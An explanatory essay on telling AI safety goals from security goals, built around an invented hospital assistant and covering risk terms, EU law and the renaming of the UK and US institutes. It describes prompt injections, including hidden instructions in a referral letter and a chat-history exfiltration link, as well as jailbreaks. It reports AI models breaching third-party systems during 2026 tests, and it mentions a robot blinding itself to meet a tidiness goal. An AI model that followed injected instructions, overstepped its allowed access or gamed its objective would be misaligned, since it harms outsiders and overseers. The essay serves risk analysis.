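# Safety goals and security goals in AI systems: choosing what to protect and settling conflicts

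## What safety and security each set out to protect

Safety work tries to keep a system from harming people and the things they depend on. Security work tries to keep the system's information and functions confidential, intact and available, usually against someone who wants to read, alter or stop them. Aviation and nuclear power have long handled safety and security separately, with different experts and rules. People in AI use the terms more loosely. Some researchers classify security problems as safety problems, and others do the reverse.

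This looseness causes practical problems, because nobody is responsible for a risk that nobody has listed. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from medicine. American makers of medical devices already worked under a framework for managing safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 so that they would consider cybersecurity explicitly. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so.

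Most of the examples that follow use one invented system, a hospital's assistant built on a language model (a program that has learned to read and write from a large amount of text). The assistant reads patients' messages and records, drafts replies, books appointments and alerts a nurse to emergencies. Suppose that it handles 10,000 messages a day and that 50 of them are emergencies.

### The basic terms

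| Term | Meaning | Example from the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, whatever caused it | Patients stop trusting the hospital's messages |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people, their rights, property or surroundings | A woman with chest pain gets treatment too late and dies |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | Her message sits in the queue for routine questions |
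| Asset | Something of value that security protects | The patient records, or the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model) |
| Threat | A possible event, usually an attack, that would compromise an asset | Someone hides instructions in a referral letter, and the assistant obeys them when it reads the letter (a prompt injection) |
| Confidentiality | Only authorised parties can read the asset | No patient can get the assistant to show another patient's record |
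| Integrity | Only authorised parties can change the asset | No outsider can alter the dose that a record gives |
| Availability | Authorised parties can use the asset when they need it | Nurses still get alerts while someone floods the assistant with junk messages |

Loss is a broader category than harm. If someone copies the model weights, the company that trained the model counts it as a loss, even though no patient is worse off that day.

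A hazard, in turn, often causes no harm. The woman whose message lands in the wrong queue may call an ambulance anyway. Engineers therefore give each hazard a number, or at least a grade. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines risk as the likelihood of a hazardous condition multiplied by the severity of its result. In one of its examples, a language model produces text that encodes bias against some groups. Khlaaf grades the severity as critical and puts the likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. If the hospital assistant misfiled one emergency in a hundred (again an illustrative figure), the hazard would arise about every second day, and deaths from it would be much rarer.

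ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard for safety terms, builds on the same idea. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, according to Zhao (2026) in *此安全非彼安全*, a paper on how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security". Someone therefore has to decide which risks are tolerable, and testing can't make that decision. Older textbook definitions leave as much open. In notes on terminology at the University of Glasgow, Johnson lists two, a system that "will not endanger human life or the environment" and "freedom from accidents or losses". Johnson asks whether "endanger" is subjective in the first and how the second treats mere incidents.

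The corresponding standard for security, ISO/IEC 27000, defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Each of these covers more in AI systems. According to Qi and colleagues, confidentiality now extends to training data, users' conversations and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). They cite a 2024 demonstration in which a prompt injection made Amazon's business assistant produce a link that sent the chat history to an attacker when the user clicked it. Integrity applies to both the data and the working of the system. In the referral-letter example, the assistant may be following an outsider's instructions even though every record is unaltered. A record in which a doctor has mistyped a dose is dangerously wrong, but its integrity in the security sense is intact because the doctor was authorised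 to change it.

Threats and hazards overlap. A hidden instruction that silences the nurse's alerts both attacks the system's integrity and leaves it in a hazardous state, which is why Khlaaf is willing to treat a threat as one type of hazard.

### Direction or intent

One way to tell safety from security is by the direction of harm. Khlaaf describes safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing agents or conditions in the environment, often adversarial ones, from harming the system. Qi and colleagues describe the two aims in nearly the same terms. So a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a safety matter, and an attacker who corrupts the car's training data is a security matter. Zhao credits a compact version of this distinction to Bloomfield and Rushby, who write about critical systems, and adds that it is not a complete definition.

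The two directions often occur in a single chain of events. An attacker compromises some property of a system, the system then behaves abnormally, and its users suffer. Qi and colleagues, who cite a 1992 paper by Burns and colleagues on this interplay, place the origin under security and the resulting harm under safety. Zhao points out that safety measures can also weaken security, because the remote diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords that engineers add for safety give attackers more ways in.

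Because threat modelling, the security practice of listing who might attack a system and how, protects a system from its surroundings, Khlaaf thinks it is a poor tool for finding out what harm a model does to the people around it. She also objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use this security term for probing a model until it writes something harmful, which she considers a safety exercise.

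A competing approach distinguishes safety from security by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, so as to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. They say an attack requires an asset, an adversary with a goal, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

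One argument for distinguishing safety from security is that they can require different tools even when the damage is the same. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy connection and attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message. Bob recomputes it, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the text. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her altered version. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

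The distinction between safety and security by intent also has a historical basis. According to Paul (2015), *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, safety engineering traditionally left out malevolent behaviour until attacks such as 9/11 and Stuxnet (malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges) pushed the writers of safety standards to include it.

### Three cases that strain both lines

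Suppose someone jailbreaks the hospital assistant by writing an input that makes the model ignore its safeguards, and gets it to explain how much of a common painkiller kills an adult. Judged by the direction of harm, there are two failures. The user has broken something in the system (security), and the system has then put dangerous advice into the world (safety). This account is sensible, but a jailbreak may not always cause a safety failure. Critics of jailbreak research argue that the bomb-making answers of today's jailbroken models are too naive to be useful in practice. If they are right, those jailbreaks are only security failures. Qi and colleagues think they still count, because the safeguard is itself something to protect.

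If intent decides the category, the whole episode falls under security, including any death. This is odd, because the same answer given to a confused patient who asked innocently would be a safety failure, and a model that never gave the answer would prevent both. The label also depends on the asker's intent, which the hospital cannot see. Qi and colleagues concede a grey area here, because people feed adversarial inputs to chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed that way. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, find intent so blurred in such cases that they propose a third dividing line. They classify threats at the level of the model, including jailbreaks, as safety failures, and threats that arise where the model connects to email, files and other software as security. Lin and colleagues would put the same jailbreak under security.

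A leak can also happen without an attacker. If the hospital has trained its model further on old correspondence, a patient might ask in good faith for a sample letter about kidney transplants and get a real one, including the name. Qi and colleagues cite work that recovered large chunks of memorised training data word for word, even from commercial chatbots, although the researchers in those studies were trying to extract it.

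Judged by intent, this is a safety failure, because nobody attacked anything. If the same patient had typed a trick to get the same letter, it would have been a security failure. The person named in the letter is harmed equally in both cases, and the obvious repair, taking the names out before training, is the same. Calling the leak a safety failure also fits poorly with security's own standard, ISO/IEC 27000, whose definition, as Zhao reports it, does not mention an attacker. Classifying by the direction of harm works no better. The harm reaches a person outside the system, which makes it a safety failure, but the leak compromised a confidential record, which is a typical security asset. Whether that record belongs to "the system" or "the surroundings" depends on where someone draws the boundary. Khlaaf herself lists privacy among the matters that the two fields share.

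The third case is the hardest. A patient once authorised her husband to manage her bookings. They have since separated, and she has forgotten about the permission. He asks the assistant when and where her next appointment is, gets a correct answer, and waits for her outside the clinic. He has not tricked anyone or exploited a flaw in the software.

Lin and colleagues' definitions do not cover the case. Their security definition requires an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations, and there was none. Their safety definition covers unintended outcomes but leaves open whose intention counts, and they limit safety-related misuse to foreseeable use that is not hostile. Elsewhere they put intentional misuse of chatbots, such as for disinformation, under security. Public bodies are no more consistent. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety issue,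 as Lin and colleagues note. The British government cited criminal misuse as one reason for renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The direction line classifies the husband's case better, as a safety problem, because the system's output contributed to harm in its surroundings. But a safety team that follows the tradition Paul describes, and considers only malfunctions and honest mistakes, would not anticipate someone like him. Zhao's account of safety leaves more room for his case because it covers both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

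Someone who has to set goals can use two separate distinctions. The first is what suffers the damage, which decides where an entry goes. Injury to a person calls for a safety goal and compromise of an asset for a security goal, and the jailbreak and the leaked letter may well need both. The second is whether an adversary is at work, which decides how to protect and how to test, because an attacker can trigger at will a failure that chance would produce once in a million uses. Qi and colleagues come close to this arrangement when they treat the object of protection and the threat model as separate dimensions. The husband then belongs on the safety list, and for that list the hospital has to consider people who mean harm as well as people who make mistakes.

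### Alignment is not the same as safety

When the assistant answered the husband, it did what the hospital had built it to do. Khlaaf makes a general argument about this kind of situation. Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match human values and intentions. She argues that alignment, in engineering terms, is a system requirement, which is a statement of what the system should do to satisfy somebody's needs. Safety engineers instead ask what harm a system could do while meeting its requirements.

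Her example is an automated car. The system requirement is that the car shall place itself in the correct lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if that would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could always meet the system requirement and still cause crashes regularly. Similarly, the hospital's managers want the assistant to offer each patient the earliest free appointment. The assistant could do this for a man who mentions a numb arm, and he might feel reassured by a friendly confirmation for Tuesday and not call for help.

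Evidence that a model follows its developer's wishes is not evidence that its deployment is safe. One could object that the system was not aligned, since its makers never intended that outcome and a full statement of their values would have included the man with the numb arm. Khlaaf anticipates a similar objection. She writes that, however good the intention, complex systems working at scale fail in ways nobody listed beforehand, and that finding those failures takes risk assessment and oversight. This seems right, and a fuller statement of values would not replace risk assessment and oversight.

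She goes further and says that alignment should not count even as a part of safety. By contrast, Qi and colleagues list it among the typical safety problems, and Lin and colleagues put it first among the areas of safety research. The disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means. Qi and colleagues use the word to cover refusing requests for child abuse material, and also the case of a robot that has to make a room free of mess and switches off its own vision so that it sees none. These problems are clearly relevant to harm, and a hospital would want the vendor to have dealt with them, but it would still have to ask who could get hurt if everything worked.

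### One word for both ideas

English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*. Qi and colleagues describe how this added preparatory work to nuclear diplomacy, though they do not report any talks that collapsed over the word. When the United States considered sharing protective techniques with other countries, it was often more feasible to share safety technology, because information about security could expose weaknesses in a country's own systems. Negotiators could only keep to that division if both sides understood it, so they had to explain the difference before they could cooperate, and take particular care in translating it.

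"Nuclear failsafe" refers to measures against the unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Zhu (2025), in *Chinese Translations of Nuclear Failsafe*, argues that China and the United States still need an agreed Chinese term for it if their discussions are to move from unofficial expert meetings towards official talks. Qi and colleagues warn of a similar problem for AI, though it is so far hypothetical. They imagine the United States proposing an agreement on "AI safety" that silently includes security, and other countries being surprised that its scope is wider than the word has meant in other fields.

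Zhao is more worried about engineers than about diplomats. In an invented example, the makers of an automated car claim in writing that they have a countermeasure for every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs a version that changes how the car perceives obstacles. If the review documents use *anquan* for both safety and security, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of dangerous situations is complete and not think to ask for an analysis of attackers. Zhao would keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from public protection and diplomacy, for security. Zhao would leave established names unchanged, conceding that laws, standards and textbooks already use *anquan* in dozens of titles. The argument relies on invented examples and the logic of classification and includes no count of real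 misunderstandings, so the size of the problem is unknown. Zhao also makes the smaller recommendation of putting the English word in brackets wherever either idea first appears. This takes almost no effort, and a hospital with a Chinese supplier could write it into the contract.

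## Deciding whose losses count

Safety goals and security goals both start from a list of losses. The people who draw up that list often settle much of it without noticing, when they decide what counts as part of the system. Three organisations build and run the invented hospital assistant. A developer trained the model and sells access to it. A software firm built the application, which connects the model to patient records, the appointment calendar and a screen where nurses see alerts. The hospital runs the application and employs the nurses. Patients can write to the assistant from a phone or computer, and can still ring the hospital.

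### Three places to draw the boundary

| Boundary | What lies inside it | Losses that come into view | A loss that stays out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights and the servers that run them | Someone copies the weights; the model explains a lethal dose | A chest-pain message waits in the wrong queue (the model has no queues) |
| The application | The model, the software around it, and its links to records, calendar and alerts | A patient sees a stranger's record; a hidden instruction silences the alerts | A nurse has stopped reading the alerts |
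| The hospital | The application, the staff, the phone lines and the patients' habits | A patient waits for a reply and does not call an ambulance | A criminal uses a stolen copy of the weights in another country |

Some losses exist only inside the widest boundary. Suppose the assistant flags all 50 of the day's emergencies and also, by mistake, 2 per cent of the other 9,950 messages (an illustrative rate). The nurses then get 249 alerts, of which 199, or about four in five, are false. A test of the model alone would show that it caught every emergency, but the false alerts waste the nurses' time, and tired nurses start to skim the alerts.

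The developer has a decent reason for its narrow boundary, since it may have thousands of customers and cannot know how each one's nurses behave. The hospital should use the widest boundary, because it is the only party in the chain that patients deal with. That boundary includes losses the hospital can't prevent, such as the theft of weights from the developer's servers. The hospital can leave those to the developer, provided that somebody writes down who is responsible and what the developer has promised.

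### Six losses and the people who bear them

| Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| A patient with an emergency gets treatment too late | The patient and the family |
| A patient takes a wrong dose because a record or a reply was wrong | The patient |
| Someone reads a record without any right to see it | The patient, and relatives whose illnesses the record mentions |
| Someone uses the assistant to find a patient, and hurts or frightens her | The patient, who may never have written to the assistant |
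| Patients cannot reach a nurse because the assistant has stopped | Patients who write, and patients who ring and now wait behind them |
| Someone copies the model weights | The developer, and anyone whom the thief attacks with the copy |

The rows deliberately leave out causes. Treatment can come too late because the assistant misfiled a message, because an attacker silenced the alerts or because a nurse skipped one. Organising the list by cause makes it easy for the safety team and the security team to each assume that the other is protecting the patient. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about a common format for incident reports, supports starting with the damage. It argues that every report needs the same information about impact, and that reports of attacks need further fields, such as the vulnerability the attacker used. Those fields matter because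 publicising a little-known weakness before anyone has repaired it mostly helps attackers.

The hospital does not appear in the right-hand column. It would lose money and trust from the damage in any of the first five rows, but only if somebody discovered that damage and traced it to the assistant. When the hospital later grades the rows, the grades will be wrong if they reflect its own embarrassment instead of the patient's injury.

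### What the law puts on the list

A hospital in the European Union cannot decide entirely for itself which losses to count. Under Article 1 of the EU AI Act, the law's purpose includes protecting fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so the hospital's list has to cover more than injuries. If the assistant ranked messages in broken German below fluent ones, the hospital would have to count that as a loss even if nobody's health suffered.

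Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This covers the separated husband who asks about his wife's appointment. Article 15 adds duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but its cybersecurity duty concerns unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The husband does not do this, so a provider that considered only the cybersecurity duty would omit his wife from the people it needs to protect.

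*For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by an AI governance lawyer at a large European company, treats Article 15 as the Act's core security duty and Articles 13 (transparency) and 14 (human oversight) as safety duties. That is roughly right, although Article 15 also covers accuracy and resistance to ordinary faults, which matter even without an attacker. The lawyer also reports that regulators often group safety and security together, then treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter when its purpose may be to stop people from getting hurt. This is one practitioner's experience, and the post includes no count of such cases.

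The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products already covered by EU product-safety law have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The hospital assistant could have either date, because the Act lists sorting emergency patients as a stand-alone use, but the same software may also qualify as a medical device. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that one duty starts sooner. From 2 December 2026, makers of text-generating systems that were on the market before August 2026 must meet the Act's transparency rules for synthetic content.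 The later dates are a poor reason to delay making the list, since the losses can happen now and EU data-protection law already covers the records.

Article 55 applies to the developer if its model is among the most capable, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Since August 2025 it has required these developers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter has one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security mitigations. The chapter also lists risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and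 harmful manipulation. The list does not include missed heart attacks. A hospital that buys from a signatory therefore learns something about how the developer protects the model's weights but very little about the first five rows of its own table.

Voluntary frameworks differ on whether to list safety and security separately. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate entries for "safe" and "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. As Qi and colleagues describe it, NIST refers readers to fields such as transportation and healthcare for safety, and to its own Cybersecurity Framework for security. The German catalogue in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) covers safety and security in one dimension, with separate dimensions for data protection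 and fairness. In each dimension, the assessor first works out how much protection the application needs, then moves to risks, objectives and measures. Separate entries encourage separate teams, a danger that the lawyer in *For Policy's Sake* concedes, while in a joint entry either safety or security can crowd out the other. For the hospital, this choice matters less than whether each loss appears somewhere. Under NIST's scheme, a leaked record could come under security or under a third entry, on privacy.

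American rules for medical devices covered accidents long before they covered attacks, so for years the law required makers to plan for only some of the ways a device could harm patients. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, could do well in the safety analysis and still accept commands from anyone on the hospital's network, because the process did not require anyone to consider who might want to change the rate. In 2014 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asked makers to list assets, threats and vulnerabilities and to estimate how an attack would affect patients, but the guidance was not binding. A 2022 law now requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the agency a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of the devices' software components.

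Even so, adding security to a process built around injury can leave other losses overlooked. In its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, the agency defined patient harm as physical injury or damage to health, and excluded the loss of confidential information. A hospital that copied this process for its assistant would catch an attacker who alters a dose, but might give little thought to one who only reads a patient's record.

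### Two institutes that changed their lists

Public bodies also choose whose losses count, and their choice can change when the government does. People were already disputing the scope of AI safety when NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute. Qi and colleagues mention an advisory panel at which some speakers worried about ever wider definitions, while others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a wide one. Research funders had drawn the line more sharply. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded that kind of research in a programme of its own.

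When Britain's AI Safety Institute began in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expects of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security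 had clearly risen over the previous 18 months.

"Security" in the new name means national security and crime prevention, which differ from protecting the AI system itself. Someone can ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen without attacking the chatbot, and the people who would suffer are outside the system. In the terms of the hospital's table, much of the institute's work concerns harm to people caused by an adversary.

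The critics objected to what the government had dropped. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told reporters that a whole range of harms the government had earlier promised to tackle through its own institute risked going unaddressed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact worried that if the government stopped examining training data, the largest internet platforms would make decisions about it in private.

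Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change. A ministerial statement ten days later, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), describes the security risks as what the team had always focused on. Kyle also said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination.

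The claim of continuity fits badly with what Sunak said in 2023, but it may still describe the staff's daily work. The institute also kept more of its earlier concerns than its critics feared. Kyle told the committee that it was still considering risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute still gives its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and it publishes research on how well chatbots persuade people. The reply is weaker on bias, because supporting new remedies is a different job from testing the most powerful models for bias before release, and Kyle did not say who would now do that testing. Narrowing the list of losses an institute covers is defensible when another named body takes up the ones it drops, and that is only partly true here.

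In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf raised a different worry, about the losses the institute still covered. The institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and Khlaaf feared that piecemeal or superficial testing in the name of security would clear models for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be free from the influence of industry partnerships. The government had announced the institute's new name and a partnership with the AI company Anthropic, to find uses for AI in public services, in the same press release.

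The American change followed on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He explained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre kept the job of testing models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons dangers, under voluntary agreements with developers. It was also told to look for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The last task added AI companies' commercial losses to those the centre was meant to prevent.

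Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement MacKenzie published for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues instead that the institute's core mission continued under another name. Carvao seems right about the stated purpose, but later events suggest that the testing continued. By October 2026 the body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes it as a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and helps test them before deployment.

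Neither institute tests whether a particular hospital's assistant recognises a heart attack. Even if a supplier advertises that a government institute has tested its model, the hospital still has to check for missed heart attacks itself.

### Losses that go missing

Operators tend to list their own losses, because they learn of those through invoices, complaints and headlines. A hospital that did this would record fines, compensation, downtime and bad press. These are real losses, but if a patient dies at home after the hospital's AI assistant misfiles her message, the hospital may suffer none of them, because her family may never learn that she wrote.

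The mistake is then hard to see in the figures. If the assistant misfiles one emergency in a hundred, the illustrative rate used earlier, and gets everything else right, its sorting accuracy across all the day's messages is 99.995 per cent, which would look excellent in a report to the board. The mistake comes to light months later, perhaps when a coroner asks for the message, or when a regulator asks the supplier for its analysis of risks to health and receives an analysis of risks to revenue. It also shows when the hospital has to decide whether to switch the assistant off for a day, because the list includes the cost of the outage but not the patients whom the outage would protect.

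Listing the patients is not enough, because some of the people who bear the losses never use the system. *When it comes to AI incidents* includes a British case in which a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials sent a fine to somebody with no connection to the scene. Neither the pedestrian nor the person fined was using the camera. A list of losses to drivers who pass the camera would have left out both of them, and the error would have been discovered only when the person fined complained.

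AI companies had a more serious version of this in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the companies' tests. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI's models reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that four versions of Anthropic's Claude had breached third parties. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that a model OpenAI was training also hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. In cases like these, the outsiders may be the last to learn what happened. The British government has been considering a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that it might apply only to the victims that operate essential services,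 such as a hospital that a model had broken into, and not to the company that developed the model.

The hospital can find most of its outsiders by asking whom each of the assistant's jobs affects besides the sender of the message. Reading records affects the sister whose breast cancer appears in a patient's family history. Booking affects the woman whose former husband still has permission, and also the man who loses the nine o'clock slot. Alerts take up nurses' time, so they affect the patient in the corridor whom the same nurse would otherwise have seen. If the hospital moves two receptionists from the phones to the assistant (again an invented detail), people who cannot or will not type, many of them old, wait longer. The assistant's records would not include them, so the hospital would have to learn about them by asking people who came to the emergency department why they had not called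 first.

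## Writing safety goals

The first loss in the hospital's table is that a patient with an emergency gets treatment too late. Nobody can test the assistant against that directly, because the illness, the ambulance and the traffic also affect the outcome. A safety goal has to name something the hospital controls and set a limit that someone can check. Engineers in different industries follow roughly the same sequence of steps to get from the loss to the goal.

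### From a loss to a limit

After naming the loss, the analyst names the hazard. The *STPA Handbook* (Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) gives strict rules for doing this in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding danger in the way the parts of a system control one another. Its definition of a hazard is close to the one used so far, but the analyst has to assume the worst conditions outside the system and may name only states that the system's designers can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind and may have no say in where the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

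The rules exclude some wordings the hospital might choose. "The model misreads the message" covers only one component's error and leaves out the nurse who skips an alert. "The assistant handles emergencies unsafely" is circular, because the hazard is supposed to explain what "unsafe" means. "Patients describe emergencies to the assistant" is part of the assistant's normal work, so the hospital can't aim to prevent it. A better wording is "a message that describes an emergency goes unread by a nurse for more than ten minutes". Like the hospital's list of losses, it leaves out causes. The ten minutes is illustrative, and doctors would have to set the actual limit.

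The hazard leads to harm only under certain conditions. The patient has to be having a heart attack rather than indigestion, and she has to wait for the reply instead of calling an ambulance. Writing these conditions down shows which of them the hospital can change. The hospital can't influence the illness, but it can put the emergency number above the message box, where she will see it before she types.

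The next step is to grade severity and probability. Khlaaf uses a scale, based partly on an American military standard, with four grades of severity and five of likelihood. An event in the top grade of severity, catastrophic, which includes death, and the middle grade of likelihood, occasional, gets the index 1C. An unread message about a heart attack is clearly catastrophic, but its likelihood is harder to grade. If the assistant recognises 98 per cent of the day's 50 emergencies, it misses one a day. That is 1 in 50 emergencies, which falls in Khlaaf's band for occasional events, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Counted per message, it is 1 in 10,000, which falls below the band. The per-message rate is so low because most messages are routine, as with the accuracy figure in the report to the board, so the hospital should count per emergency.

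No standard supplies the limit. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level (American edition, AAMI 2019). One reason, given in its introduction, is that the people involved can weigh a risk differently against the expected benefit. The hospital might start by finding out how often its receptionists missed emergencies on the phone. Suppose its doctors decide that, in any 30 days, no more than one message describing an emergency should go unread by a nurse for more than ten minutes.

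The last step, the check, is difficult here because missed emergencies are hidden among the unflagged messages. With the false alerts from the earlier example, the assistant flags 248 messages a day and leaves 9,752 unflagged, one of which is an emergency. A nurse who reread 500 unflagged messages a day would find a missed emergency about once every 20 days. It is much quicker to look for messages that emergency department patients sent in the hours before they came in. This count is a minimum because it leaves out anyone who died at home or went to another hospital.

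Testing before launch is demanding too. The limit allows one miss in the 1,500 emergencies that arrive in 30 days. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no worse than that, the hospital would need to run about 4,500 realistic test emergencies, as many as arrive in three months, without a miss.

### What a second check has to catch

At 98 per cent, the assistant misses 30 emergencies in 30 days. If the limit is one miss, a second check has to catch 29 of those 30, or 96.7 per cent. Even then, the hospital meets its limit only on average. A system that averages one miss in 30 days will, by chance, have two or more in about a quarter of 30-day periods. To stay within the limit in 19 periods out of 20, the second check would have to catch nearly 99 per cent of the emergencies the assistant misses.

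The supplier can offer a second model that also recognises 98 per cent of emergencies, so it too misses 30 of the 1,500. Whether adding it meets the goal depends on how many of those 30 messages the first model also misses. The 98 per cent figure doesn't show this, because it is measured across all 1,500 emergencies.

| Overlap between the two models' misses | Caught by the second model, of the first model's 30 misses | Still missed in 30 days |
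|---|---|---|
| Only what chance produces | 29.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 messages in common | 20 | 10 |
| All 30 in common | 0 | 30 |

The second model scores 98 per cent in every row. The first row is the least likely, because some messages are hard for any model that learned from similar text. A man who writes "my arm has felt funny since breakfast, sorry to bother you" uses none of the words that usually go with a heart attack. If both models rely on those words, both will classify his message as routine. So the hospital should test the second model on messages that the first one missed, and ignore its score on the rest.

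Multiplying the probabilities of two failures can make a system look safer than it is, because the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. In Boeing's 787, one failure caused the other. The maker of the plane's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the aircraft also had a system that would open valves to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not open.

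A nurse makes a better second check than another model, provided that she reads the message before she sees how the assistant has filed it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes a similar problem among safety engineers who review a hazard analysis drafted by an AI system. They spend most of their effort checking what the draft contains and little looking for what it omits. Siddique estimated the share spent on checking at 60 to 70 per cent but did not measure it. In Siddique's model, reviewers avoid this problem only if they do their own analysis before they see the AI's. A nurse who sees the label "routine" before she reads the message is probably in a similar position.

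The hospital could also base the second check on different information. For example, a rule could send a nurse any message that mentions a new symptom if the patient's record shows heart disease. The rule would catch the man with the funny arm, however he phrases it, if his record shows heart disease, but it would add false alerts to a screen that already has too many.

### How three engineering methods get there

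Under ISO 14971 the manufacturer traces the chain from a hazard, through a foreseeable sequence of events, to a hazardous situation and then to harm. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, compares them with its criteria, reduces the risk where necessary, evaluates the overall residual risk, and continues to collect information after the sale. Sources differ on what counts as a hazard. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* gives the standard's definition, a "potential source of harm", and includes software errors among its examples. The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, treats wrong information as one of the causes that lead to a hazard, because a wrong display can't injure anyone directly. The hospital may therefore find that its supplier's risk file classifies the misfiled message differently than it expected, but this matters little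 as long as the file traces how the message could harm the patient.

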